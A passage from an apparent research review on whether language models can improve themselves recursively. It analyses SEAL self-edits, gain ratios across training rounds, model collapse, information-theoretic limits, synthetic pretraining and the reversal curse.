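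People could hand these decisions over to the model one at a time. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that, with enough computing power, a model might discover a good format for self-edits without a prompt. Cheong and colleagues let the model decide the template and key training settings, while keeping next-token prediction as the fixed way of updating the weights, but the results were still worse than those from the best human-written instruction. Giving a system more of these decisions therefore makes it more autonomous but not necessarily better.

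SEAL's result is easiest to misread when it comes to **larger later improvements**. In the single-passage test, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the gain the model got from its own notes on an unfamiliar passage. The resources weren't strictly equal, because reinforcement learning made the notes more detailed, and asking for longer notes also helps. Still, this is a real improvement in the model's ability to learn.

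For the process to compound, a model that writes better notes would also have to make the next round of *outer* training more productive. Zweiger and colleagues saw diminishing returns after two rounds. They suggest that the model quickly settled into one style, breaking each passage into small facts that are easy to learn.

### Is learning to learn enough?

SEAL's defenders can reasonably argue that it does more than ingest data, because its outer loop trains the model's ability to learn, which researchers call meta-learning. This ability also transfers, since a model that had practised on single passages wrote useful notes for 200 passages at once. Zweiger and colleagues report similar or larger gains when they started from other instructions, such as a request to rewrite the passage.

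Better data ingestion could also conceivably lead to improvements that compound. The SEAL paper proposes training a model to write fresh pretraining text for future models. If those models were stronger, and therefore better at writing such text for their own successors, each generation could help the next. Nobody has shown that this would happen.

SEAL has only one level of learning to learn, and a fixed procedure provides it. Reinforcement learning improves the model's note-writing, and the notes improve its knowledge, but neither improves the reinforcement learning. A model that has learned from a biology article can answer more questions about biology. It might also write slightly better notes on the next biology article, but there is no reason to expect better notes on a court ruling or a software manual.

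Zweiger and colleagues mention a variation that strengthens this reply. A separate "teacher" model could write the self-edits and be trained by reinforcement learning to help a "student" model improve. The algorithm would be the same, but split between two networks it would look very much like Yudkowsky's non-recursive optimisation, in which one component optimises another. SEAL uses one network for both jobs, so "self-edit" is an accurate name, but sharing weights doesn't by itself make the process recursive.

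The reply is right under the stricter definitions. Pu and colleagues distinguish standard meta-learning from RSI on the same ground, that the rule that updates the learner stays fixed. Yampolskiy likewise discusses meta-learning under ordinary self-improvement. But it would be unreasonable to require a system to be able to revise everything. Even a Gödel machine can't rewrite its clock or the rewards it receives from outside, and Yampolskiy leaves open whether a recursive system needs some unchanging parts, such as its goals or the module that checks its work.

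Requiring an editable improver is reasonable because people have built one. Hyperagents, a system described by Zhou and colleagues (2026), has one agent that performs tasks and a "meta-agent" that proposes improvements and whose own code can be revised. The system changes program code rather than a model's weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that some systems do improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that existing studies don't establish reliably accelerating improvement. SEAL goes further than data ingestion but not as far as such systems, because the part of it that learns to learn can't change how that learning happens.

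### An experiment that could detect recursion

Repeating SEAL's loop and plotting the score wouldn't settle whether the improver is getting better. The curve might flatten because the remaining questions are harder, even though the improver is stronger than before. It might also rise because the model began the later rounds with more knowledge, while the improver stayed the same. Pu and colleagues recommend "paired continuations" instead, which compare what happens with and without the revised mechanism under matched budgets. For a self-editing model, the experiment could go like this:

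1. Give the system a fixed amount of computing and let it revise its own outer loop, for example by changing how it selects self-edits or what it rewards. Keep both the original system and the revised one.
2. Make two identical copies of a model's weights. Train one copy with the original outer loop and the other with the revised loop, using the same documents and the same amount of computing. Test both on questions that played no part in the revision.
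3. Now give both systems a third training procedure that neither has worked on, and ask each to improve it with an equal budget.
4. Train identical copies of a model with the two resulting procedures, and compare them on new questions.

If the original loop in step 2 raises the score from 47% to 50% and the revised loop raises it from 47% to 53%, the system has improved its improver once. This is useful, but it could be a one-off. The evidence of recursion comes from step 4. If the revised system is also better at *improving a training procedure*, the gain has carried over to the activity that produced it. The experimenters would then need to repeat the whole comparison over several generations to see whether the advantage lasts.

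The identical starting weights are essential because they make it possible to distinguish a better way of learning from a larger stock of knowledge. The researchers would also need many repetitions, because the scores are noisy. They would have to report the computing time spent finding the revision as well as its benefit, since a revision that took a thousand hours of computing to find and saves ten is not much of an improvement.

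The published version of SEAL couldn't be used in this experiment because it can't propose changes to its outer loop. Cheong and colleagues' system comes closer because its model rewrites part of the procedure, but they deliberately restricted the problem to a single round of self-improvement.

### Does a self-improver need a model of itself?

A model trained with SEAL chooses what to learn from but cannot inspect its weights, and Zweiger and colleagues regard putting those weights in the prompt as infeasible. Zhang and colleagues argue that this sort of limitation is a fundamental obstacle, because sustained RSI without human help requires "introspection", meaning the ability of a system to simulate its own operation and use the result to decide how to change. They stress that introspection in this sense has nothing to do with conscious experience.

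In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann wondered why machines seem able to build only things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve. He proposed a machine that carries a blueprint of itself. The machine copies the blueprint, builds an offspring by following one copy, and attaches the other copy to the offspring. Machines of this kind could build successors at least as complex as themselves if they were above a certain complexity, but below it they would degenerate from one generation to the next.

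Programs can refer to themselves in a similar way. A "quine" is a program that prints its own source code, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene generalizes this. For any computable function *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes, some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). Zhang and colleagues choose an *f* that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code accordingly. Kleene's theorem implies that some program does all of this to itself. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this kind of structure, and they call the point at which a system acquires this structure the introspection threshold.

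They also prove a narrower claim about any finite system that can work out and carry out any edit to any part of its own code without being given that code from outside. Such a system must hold a complete description of itself, because to output the result of even an edit that changes nothing, it has to write out its entire code. The description can't be a literal copy, since a finite text can't contain a full copy of itself plus anything else, so it must be a blueprint, along with some machinery for expanding it.

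This argument depends almost entirely on its assumptions. A system doesn't need to be able to make any edit to any part of itself to improve recursively. If it could revise only its training data, its prompts and the code of its outer loop, each version might still be better than the last at producing the next. The assumption that nobody supplies the system with its own code is also doubtful in practice, since models run on computers that store their weights and training programs as ordinary files. Zhang and colleagues answer that a system that gets its code this way still depends on outside support. That dependence is a reason not to call the system autonomous, but it doesn't stop improvements from compounding.

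Salvaggio's question about the "self" also applies here. If the system includes the training program as well as the model, gradient descent already calculates a useful change to every weight without anything resembling self-understanding. Even a complete self-description may not help much. For example, a quine can reproduce all of its own code but has no means of improving it. Zhang and colleagues accept that their conjecture doesn't guarantee rising performance, and prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite is an improvement.

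The evidence on existing models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests some inside knowledge, and another study of 21 models that found no such advantage. They point out that self-improvement loops tend to level off, as one would expect below a threshold. But unreliable evaluators could cause the same plateau, and so could model collapse, the loss of variety when models train on text from earlier models. They acknowledge that collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

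A more modest version of the idea is easier to believe and test. SEAL has to train and test a copy of the model for every self-edit because it has no way to predict which ones will work. A model that could predict how a self-edit would change it could skip most of those trials. Researchers could ask a model to rank its self-edits before fine-tuning, then compare the ranking with the measured results. If the predictions became more accurate with training, and this made later rounds of training more productive for the same amount of compute, partial self-knowledge would be contributing to recursion well below any threshold.

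## Do the gains grow when the loop is repeated?

If SEAL's loop compounded, a second round of reinforcement learning would help at least as much as the first. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with each of five instructions for writing self-edits, which gives a little evidence. The table shows the percentage of questions the model got right in the single-passage test.

| Instruction to the model | Untrained | After round 1 | After round 2 | First gain | Second gain |
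|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 | +3.1 | −0.6 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 | +6.5 | +0.6 |
| Rewrite the passage in a few ways | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 | +5.5 | +5.9 |

The second gain was smaller than the first in four of the five rows, and the average gain fell from 5.0 points to 1.9. Only the question-and-answer format did slightly better the second time. (The paper puts the total improvement at roughly 6 to 11 points for every instruction, but its own figures for the long list come to 2.5.)

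Without any training, replacing the request for implications with a request to rewrite the passage raised the score by 9.7 points, to 49.4%. Two rounds of reinforcement learning on the original prompt raised it by 7.3 points, to 47.0%. Training is still useful, since it also raised the rewrite prompt's score. But if the improver includes the people who run the system, their choice of prompt could contribute more in this experiment than training did.

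Much of the gain from training may have come from making up for weak instructions. The two instructions that started lowest gained the most, and the gap between the best and the worst narrowed from 12.1 points to 8.6. A model can learn to add detail without being instructed to, but it only needs to learn this once. The rewrite prompt doesn't fit this explanation very well, because it started highest and still gained 6.2 points. Either way, the model still had room to improve on the test, since it does far better with the passages in its prompt.

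### The growth ratio

Suppose the first round adds *g* points, and every later round adds *r* times as much as the round before it. After *n* rounds, the total gain is

*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … + *gr*ⁿ⁻¹ = *g*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is below 1, *r*ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total gain approaches *g*/(1 − *r*). With a first gain of 4 points and a ratio of one half, the total gain never exceeds 8 points. If *r* is 1, every round adds another 4 points, and if *r* is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

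The formula gives very different forecasts for the prompts in the table. The implications prompt has a ratio of 3.3/4.0, or about 0.83, so its total gain would approach 23 points and its score would level off near 63%. The rewrite prompt has a ratio of 0.05, so it has almost no gain left. The question-and-answer prompt has a ratio of 1.07, and if that continued, its score would pass 100% in the ninth round.

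That last forecast is impossible, of course, and it shows that a percentage is the wrong yardstick for recursive self-improvement. No score out of 100 can keep up a ratio of 1 forever. A suitable measure would have no ceiling, such as the number of new documents a model can absorb to a fixed standard of accuracy per hour of computing. RSI needs *r* to stay at or above 1 on a measure of this kind, with the same resources in every round. (Strictly speaking, gains can shrink every time and still add up without limit, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But that series takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten times its first term, which nobody would call an explosion.)

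Two rounds are too few to determine *r*, even for SEAL. The test has 974 questions, so a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points, assuming the questions are independent. With measured second gains of 0.6 or 0.3 points, the true gains could easily be zero or negative.

The ratio is even less certain than the gains, because both gains depend on the score after round 1. Suppose that score was too high by chance on the implications prompt, and the model's true score was 42.7% instead of 43.7%, a difference of about ten questions. The gains would then be 3.0 and 4.3 points, a ratio of 1.4, and the gains would be growing. If the score was too low by the same amount, the gains would be 5.0 and 2.3 points, a ratio of 0.46, and they would be shrinking.

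The results also depend partly on luck, because each round drew on only 50 passages and a different 50 would have produced a somewhat different model. And two gains give only one ratio, so we can't tell whether the ratio stays constant. The drop in the average gain is better evidence than any one row, and it agrees with the diminishing returns that the MIT group reports for later rounds. Still, all we can conclude from the table is that it shows no sign of compounding.

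### Four rounds with templates of the model's own

Cheong and colleagues' experiment, in which Qwen3-8B wrote its own self-edit templates, ran longer, with four rounds of outer training. In each round, a program tested 750 self-edits of the same 50 passages on clones of the model, then trained the model on the most successful ones for the next round. For comparison, the group ran two of SEAL's fixed instructions through the same process.

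The table shows accuracy on 200 other passages. Most figures have a 95% range of about 3 points either way. In the last column, the model could also consult the archive of its best and worst templates.

| Rounds of training | "Implications" | "Rewrite" | Own templates | Own templates, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
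| 3 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

The jump from 4.4% to 39.5% came mostly from correcting a mistake. The model's first template set the learning rate so high that the update ruined the clone. Two templates with the same fault entered the archive as examples of failure, and the model then chose a lower rate. Avoiding recorded mistakes is useful for a self-improving system, but here it produced one large gain, one small gain and then a decline.

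The archive stopped changing after that. No new template beat the top two, and none did badly enough to displace the bottom two, so the model kept receiving the same four examples. The researchers had seeded the top of the archive with SEAL's two best instructions, the rewrite prompt and the long list of implications. The model's templates converged on a blend of the two, a prompt for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications. At its best, the blend scored about five points below the plain rewrite prompt used without outer training.

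Without the archive, the model settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. One template asked for comparisons such as "X is like a gear in a machine", which seems poor preparation for answering factual questions about a Wikipedia article. The researchers had urged the model to be unconventional and to prefer risky ideas, which may explain where the metaphors came from but not why they survived four rounds of selection.

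Cheong and colleagues blame the selection step. For each passage, the program kept the two best templates that had produced a gain. A template only slightly better than the others could therefore appear many times in the next training set, and a model fine-tuned on that set wrote more templates like it. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the five templates in a round rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. By then the templates were so alike that choosing the best ones made very little difference.

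The archive's worst starting example suggests that complete freedom would not have helped. It came from a trial in which the MIT group gave SEAL's model a passage with no instruction and let it write anything. Training the model on that text lowered its accuracy to 13.8%, less than half its score with no update.

The most troubling result is that the rewrite prompt's score fell. In SEAL's experiment, the score for the same prompt rose from 49.4% to 55.6%, but here it started at almost the same level and fell to 40.7%. The average rewrite got worse even on the 50 training passages, although each round trained the model on the rewrites that had scored best.

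Cheong and colleagues noticed that the rewrites were also getting shorter. A longer rewrite covers more facts, but each extra sentence could get one wrong. Selection may therefore have favoured short rewrites, and the model may have learned over several rounds to leave facts out. Lists of implications grew longer and their performance held steady, which fits this hypothesis, although character counts are only indirect evidence for it. Luck probably contributed too, because with about five questions per passage, chance must decide many of the winning rewrites.

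Several differences from SEAL could explain the reversal. SEAL trains the clone on both the passage and the notes, but Cheong and colleagues left out the passage to measure the effect of the notes alone. Their model had already had extensive reinforcement learning, while SEAL's had only been pretrained, and they kept training settings that suited the older model. They also selected two winners per passage instead of one and used a different model as the grader. Together, these changes lowered the implications prompt's score from 39.7% to 20.3% before any outer training.

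The missing passage may be the most important of these, because a passage written by people stays the same from round to round and can correct notes that have drifted. Cheong and colleagues suspect that long-running self-editing will need a fixed text like this, or self-edits that don't reward compression.

### Why a closed loop runs down

The simplest possible loop has no selection in it. A model writes text, a successor trains on all of it, and the successor writes the text for the next generation. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show that such a loop has no tendency to improve anything. Let *Q* be the probabilities that the old model assigns to different texts, and *R* those of its successor. The successor's average loss is

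E₍X∼Q₎ [ −log *R*(*X*) ] = *H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

Here *H*(*Q*) is the entropy of the old model's output. It measures how unpredictable that output is, and the successor can't change it. *D*(*Q*‖*R*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the successor departs from the old model and is zero only when the two are the same. The ideal successor is therefore an exact copy. If the old model names the right ferry company 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%, so does its perfectly trained successor.

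Real successors train on a limited sample, which makes things worse. Zenil and colleagues measure the variety in a model's answers by *V* = 1 − Σ*q*ᵢ², where *q*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i*. This is the chance that two random answers differ. If each generation simply adopts the frequencies in a sample of *N* answers from the generation before, then on average

*V*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/*N*) *V*ₜ

In the ferry example, *V* starts at 0.42. With samples of ten answers, it falls to an average of about 0.15 after ten generations, and eventually every answer is the same. Nothing in the process favours the correct answer, so the chance that every answer ends up naming the wrong company is 30%, the same as the wrong answer's share at the start.

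In a *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original distribution and degenerate, a process called model collapse. Chen and colleagues trace the pessimistic view of self-training to this paper. Rare facts are lost first because they are easily missed in sampling. A fact that appears in one text out of ten thousand has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of ten thousand texts, and once it's gone, later generations can't recover it. Cheong and colleagues' templates narrowed in a related way, but the selection step removed more of the variety than chance did.

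A loop can do better than copying the model's outputs if it selects among them. When there are no correct answers to select by, a common substitute is the model's own confidence or a majority vote among its attempts. This tends to make the model more likely to give the answers it already favoured, which researchers call sharpening. In one simple version, each round squares the probability of every answer and rescales them to add up to 1. A model that starts by giving the right one of two answers 60% of the time would give it 69% of the time after one round, then 84%, 96% and 99.8% after the next three.

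The second gain in this example is about one and a half times the first, and the third is also larger than the first, yet the improvement will clearly stop. This is another reason not to infer much from the results with SEAL's question-and-answer prompt. Sharpening also lowers accuracy just as strongly when the model favors a wrong answer. On a question where the model starts at 40%, accuracy falls to 31%, then 16%, then 4%. Over a whole exam of questions like these, the final score is the share on which the model initially favored the right answer.

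Sharpening can still be very useful, because models often have abilities that they don't reliably use. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis (Yang, 2026), describes a competitive reasoning model made by fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Yang argues that a model can't learn mathematics from 1,000 questions, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Something similar may be true of SEAL, whose outer loop used a hundred examples in total. If those examples mainly drew out an existing ability to write notes, the gains would come quickly and then stop, which is roughly what happened.

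A model can also select training data by judging its own answers. Methods such as self-rewarding training do this, because a model can often recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, 30% contain mistakes it can detect, and 20% contain mistakes it can't. If it discards the answers with mistakes it can detect and trains on the rest, its accuracy rises to 50/70, or about 71%. Another round adds nothing unless the model also gets better at judging, because it can't detect any of the remaining mistakes.

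Zweiger and colleagues make this objection to methods that rely on a model's own judgement. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment consistent with it, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single check against something outside the model, in the third round, was enough to restart progress.

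### What information theory rules out

The data-processing inequality sets a limit on every loop that has no new input, however cleverly it selects. Let *M* be some fact about the world, *D* the documents available, *B* whatever the model already knows, and *Y* its output after any amount of processing. If the processing has no other access to the fact, then

*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *D*, *B*)

*I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the newspaper article doesn't mention the ferry's fare and the model has no other clue, no amount of note-taking will reveal the fare. A note might still include a made-up fare, but whether such inventions do harm is a separate question.

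This theorem explains little about why SEAL's gains stalled. The passages contain the answers to the test questions, and the model can find most of them when given the text. SEAL's best score in the table, 55.6%, is far below what the model can achieve with the text, so the loop stalled before it ran out of information to learn. There must be other causes, perhaps the model's tendency to settle into one style of note or the limits of a single short update.

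Zenil and colleagues accept this general point. The inequality applies equally to good and bad methods, so it doesn't show which method will get closest to the ceiling. They mainly argue that training a model to match its own output gives it no direction in which to improve. Their argument doesn't rule out self-improvement, but it implies that a loop needs a criterion that the model's current beliefs don't determine.

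They call the missing ingredient "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models and testing them. A neural network that does this counts too, so the term isn't limited to old-fashioned rule-based AI. They say that Fable and Astra, recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, already incorporate some of it. So the argument rules out one kind of loop, and it isn't clear that anyone building frontier systems relies on that kind alone.

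### Outside data

The most obvious remedy is to keep adding material that the model didn't write. How much does a loop need? Chen and colleagues repeat an earlier version of Zenil's argument, according to which decline follows if the outside share of the training data shrinks towards zero. The revised paper withdraws this as too strong. It uses a simple model in which each generation mixes a fixed outside distribution *P* with the current model's distribution:

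*Q*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ*P* + (1 − *α*ₜ)*Q*ₜ

If *α*ₜ is the share of outside data in round *t*, that round multiplies the remaining discrepancy between the model and the outside data by 1 − *α*ₜ. The product of these factors gives the fraction of the original discrepancy that remains. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, that fraction is 1/(*t* + 1) after *t* rounds. After 99 rounds, only a hundredth of the discrepancy remains, even though outside data makes up less than 1% of the next mixture. But if the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the discrepancy never falls below half its original size.

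These sums assume the model learns each mixture perfectly. With finite samples, increasing the number of outside examples each round is enough to control the noise, even as their share of the mixture falls.

This is reassuring about collapse but is little evidence for RSI. The best outcome in the model is a perfect match with *P*, and each round removes less error than the one before. The first removes half of the original error, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. Fresh documents would avoid this ceiling because *P* would keep changing. A SEAL-like system that read the news every day would keep learning, but its progress would depend on the supply of news unless reading today's articles also made it better at learning from tomorrow's.

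### Checkable answers and self-play

Outside checks on a model's work can be as useful as outside documents. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is, and a test suite does much the same for a program. In these fields, the model can write all of its own training data and still be corrected from outside. Chen and colleagues' review found that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement used the most reliable evaluators. They rank formal proof checkers first, followed by running code, models acting as judges, and finally the model's own confidence. They describe this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law.

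Even a reliable evaluator doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning on programming tasks in which the reward depended on whether the code worked. The success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and two standard ways of restraining the updates didn't prevent the collapse. Because the reward was sound, the problem must have come from the training.

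Self-play is the best-known example of a training loop that generates its own data. A chess or Go program can produce nearly all of its training games by playing against itself, and the rules determine who wins. The opponent improves as the program does, so the games don't become too easy, as a fixed set of reading questions would. Systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero apply self-play to language models, with one role posing problems and another solving them, and no tasks written by people.

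How far the gains can grow depends on the training target. SPIN, another method described as self-play, trains a model against its own earlier versions, but the goal is to make its output indistinguishable from a set of human-written examples. In theory, it stops improving once it matches them. A chess program trained to win has no such limit short of perfect play.

Language models run into trouble when they have to pose the problems as well as solve them. Chen and colleagues report that problem-posing models tend to converge on the narrow band of problems that earns them a reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn. This resembles the convergence of Cheong and colleagues' templates. One study in the review concludes that collapse is the normal outcome unless the designers control both what enters the training set and what ties the reward to reality.

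Zenil and colleagues don't regard chess, proofs or code as counterexamples to their argument, because something outside the model decides what counts as success. Their harder case is open-ended improvement, where the system would have to widen its own goals and tests as it improved, and might end up measuring only its agreement with itself. Nobody has a general solution to this problem, though a system could improve a lot in mathematics and programming before it needed one.

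### Computation can make old information usable

The most interesting reply is that real models have limited time and memory, so further computation can let them use information they couldn't use before, even though it adds none in the formal sense. The data-processing inequality applies to all the information in a document, including whatever would take a thousand years to work out. For example, a large number completely determines its factors, but someone who needs them still has to compute them.

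Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of *n* positions, one of which contains a 1 while the others contain 0. Anyone who reads the whole list knows where the 1 is, and gains log₂ *n* bits. Someone who has time to check only *b* positions gains, on average,

log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) log₂(*n* − *b*)

Checking the full list of 1,024 positions gives the learner 10 bits, and checking half of it gives 5.5. The list stays the same, and only the learner's effort changes. Self-edits seem to work in a similar way. Two sentences far apart in an article may together imply that a new ferry line gives travellers their first direct crossing, and a note that states this saves the model from having to make the connection later.

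Yang's thesis probably provides the best evidence of how far this can go. Its first method, EntiGraph, starts with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in each text, then writes about how they relate, taking two or three at a time. This makes the notes varied, since a book with only 50 such entities has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples. The method produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the originals. Yang and colleagues then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this synthetic text, a technique they call synthetic continued pretraining.

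The model's accuracy on questions about the books rose by about the same number of points each time the amount of synthetic text doubled. By the end, its accuracy without access to the books had improved 80% as much as it would have if the model could consult them. Repeated paraphrasing did much worse, and its benefit soon faded. Similarly, in the comparison of SEAL with SPA, the more varied notes produced better results once there were enough of them.

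On a logarithmic curve, more computing power keeps bringing gains, but with diminishing returns. If every round adds the same amount of text, the third batch helps 58% as much as the second, and the fourth helps 42% as much as the second. Computing would have to double each round to keep the gains level. EntiGraph also isn't self-improvement, as Yang acknowledges, because GPT-4 wrote the notes for a much smaller model. Some of the gain could have come from GPT-4.

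Yang's second method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, does not use a teacher. The researchers first search a pretraining collection for pairs of documents on related subjects, then train a model to write one member of a pair when given the other. For example, the model might write a programming tutorial from a scientific paper, or a critical essay from a novel. It then writes new documents from a vast number of existing ones, and the researchers pretrain a language model on the old and new documents together. Ordinary pretraining makes little use of the connections between documents because it handles them more or less separately. The synthetic documents put some of those connections into a form it can use.

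To test this, the researchers compared models trained with the same amount of computing. One model saw the same limited collection of text repeatedly, while another, the ideal case, had access to 20 times as much distinct text. Training on synthetic documents closed about 43% of the gap between the two on question-answering for a model with 3 billion parameters, and about 58% for one with 6 billion. This required no new outside facts or help from a stronger model, so a system can get more out of data it already has.

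These figures come from one pass through the method, so they give a first gain but no growth ratio. Measuring that ratio would require using the improved model to build a better document writer, pretraining again on its output, and comparing the new gain with the first at equal compute. The larger model closed a larger share of the gap, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that stronger models may benefit more from synthetic documents. But that model was stronger because the researchers made it larger, so the result can't show whether a model strengthened by its own synthetic text would gain as much the next time.

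## Would a self-editing model have to generalise better?

SEAL's scores may have levelled off early because the model generalised poorly, meaning that it did badly on questions or tasks that differed from those it trained on. A self-editing model could fail to generalise in three ways. It might be able to use a fact only in the form in which it trained on it. It might write useful notes on encyclopedia passages but not on code or mathematics. And it might absorb new material without getting better at improving AI systems, which recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires. Nearly all of the published experiments concern the use of individual facts, so there is little evidence about the kind of generalisation that RSI most depends on.

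### The reversal curse

The best-known failure is that a model fine-tuned on a fact stated in one order can fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model answered 96.7% of questions correctly when they kept this order (who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?), but only 0.1% when they reversed it (who is Uriah Hawthorne?). It failed even though the training text included thirty paraphrases of each fact, along with other facts in both orders to demonstrate the pattern. A model can easily reverse the fact when the sentence is in its prompt.

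The way models train explains much of this. The loss at each word depends only on the probability of that word given the words before it. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne therefore makes his name more probable after the title, but no term in the loss concerns the probability of the title after his name, even though the reversed sentence would mean the same thing. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that a simplified one-layer network trained only on facts in one direction gives every candidate answer to a reversed question exactly the same score.

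Ordinary fine-tuning still has this problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model with four billion parameters, and its accuracy on reversals was close to 0%. Hiding some of the words in each fact and training the model to restore them raised accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. But when the hidden words never included the entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy went back to 0%. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse looked no more connected than two unrelated facts. The training seems to have stored the reverse as a separate memory instead of making the original one work in both directions.

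Ma and colleagues found a simpler remedy that doesn't show the model any reversed facts. They added trivially true statements, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversals rose from near zero to 50%. This is compatible with the masking result, since the added statements also train the model to produce Alice's name, though never in response to her husband's name.

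The reversal curse has weakened in the largest models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could reproduce each fact in its original context, then asked about it directly and in reverse. Of the facts it could reproduce, GPT-5 without reasoning recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine points to two. Reversal did no harm on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the model has the association but can't always retrieve it.

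These results are weaker evidence about self-editing than they seem. GPT-5's training data probably included most of these facts many times, in both orders, whereas a self-editing model has to learn from a single article. That makes it much more like the fine-tuned models that scored near zero.

### The same facts, in the prompt or in the weights

Reversal is one case of a wider gap. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of material with putting the same material in its prompt. Most of the datasets used made-up words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), so that facts learned in pretraining could not help. The largest dataset described a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents.

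On Berglund's celebrity dataset, the model was nearly perfect at reversals when the data was in its prompt, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. Guessing among the test's four names would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always preferred names it had practised producing. Putting the data in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning on syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements, although fine-tuning did beat chance there.

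Fine-tuning worked better when the facts were connected to each other. In the hierarchy, the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because it could also infer the answer from other statements. For example, having learned that eagles have wings makes it easier for a model to get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird".

The researchers then had a language model write out inferences while the material was in its prompt. It rephrased and reversed single sentences, and inferred what followed from each document when combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences brought the score on the celebrity reversals close to that of putting the material in the prompt, and often did better than prompting on the hierarchy. This is essentially SEAL's inner loop without the reinforcement learning, and Zweiger and colleagues cite it as one of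 the results they built on.

It also shows why training on implications helps. Once the notes include "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", fine-tuning trains the model to make the prediction that the reversed question requires. The model generalises while writing the notes, when it has the text in its context, and fine-tuning stores the results. If Coda-Forno and colleagues are right about separate memory entries, the model has stored several versions of the fact rather than one it can use more flexibly.

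This works well for one article but scales badly. Twenty facts form 190 pairs, and a thousand facts form 499,500. Most pairs imply nothing interesting, but the model has to write its notes before it knows which ones will matter. (Reversing everything mechanically would be worse, since "all eagles are birds" doesn't mean that all birds are eagles.)

A self-editing model also can't write notes containing an inference that it is unable to make with the text in its prompt. In the hardest part of Lampinen's test, the documents gave only one fact about a category, which was the larger category it belonged to, and the questions were about everything that followed from that fact. Having the documents in the prompt barely helped.

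Putting material in the prompt doesn't always work better than fine-tuning on it. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the material in its prompt than after fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages with fixed grammars. Fine-tuning did better on new examples like those in training, and the two did equally well on examples of a different kind. So models can learn general rules through their weights. Generalising from fine-tuning seems to be hardest with new facts that appear in only one form.

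### Acting on the news

Reversals and syllogisms are rather artificial. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested whether a model could act on what it had learned. They wrote 75 invented news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events, with five questions for each. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*)·*y*, and one question is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (28). Another item reports a signal from an alien civilisation, and one question is whether we are alone in the universe.

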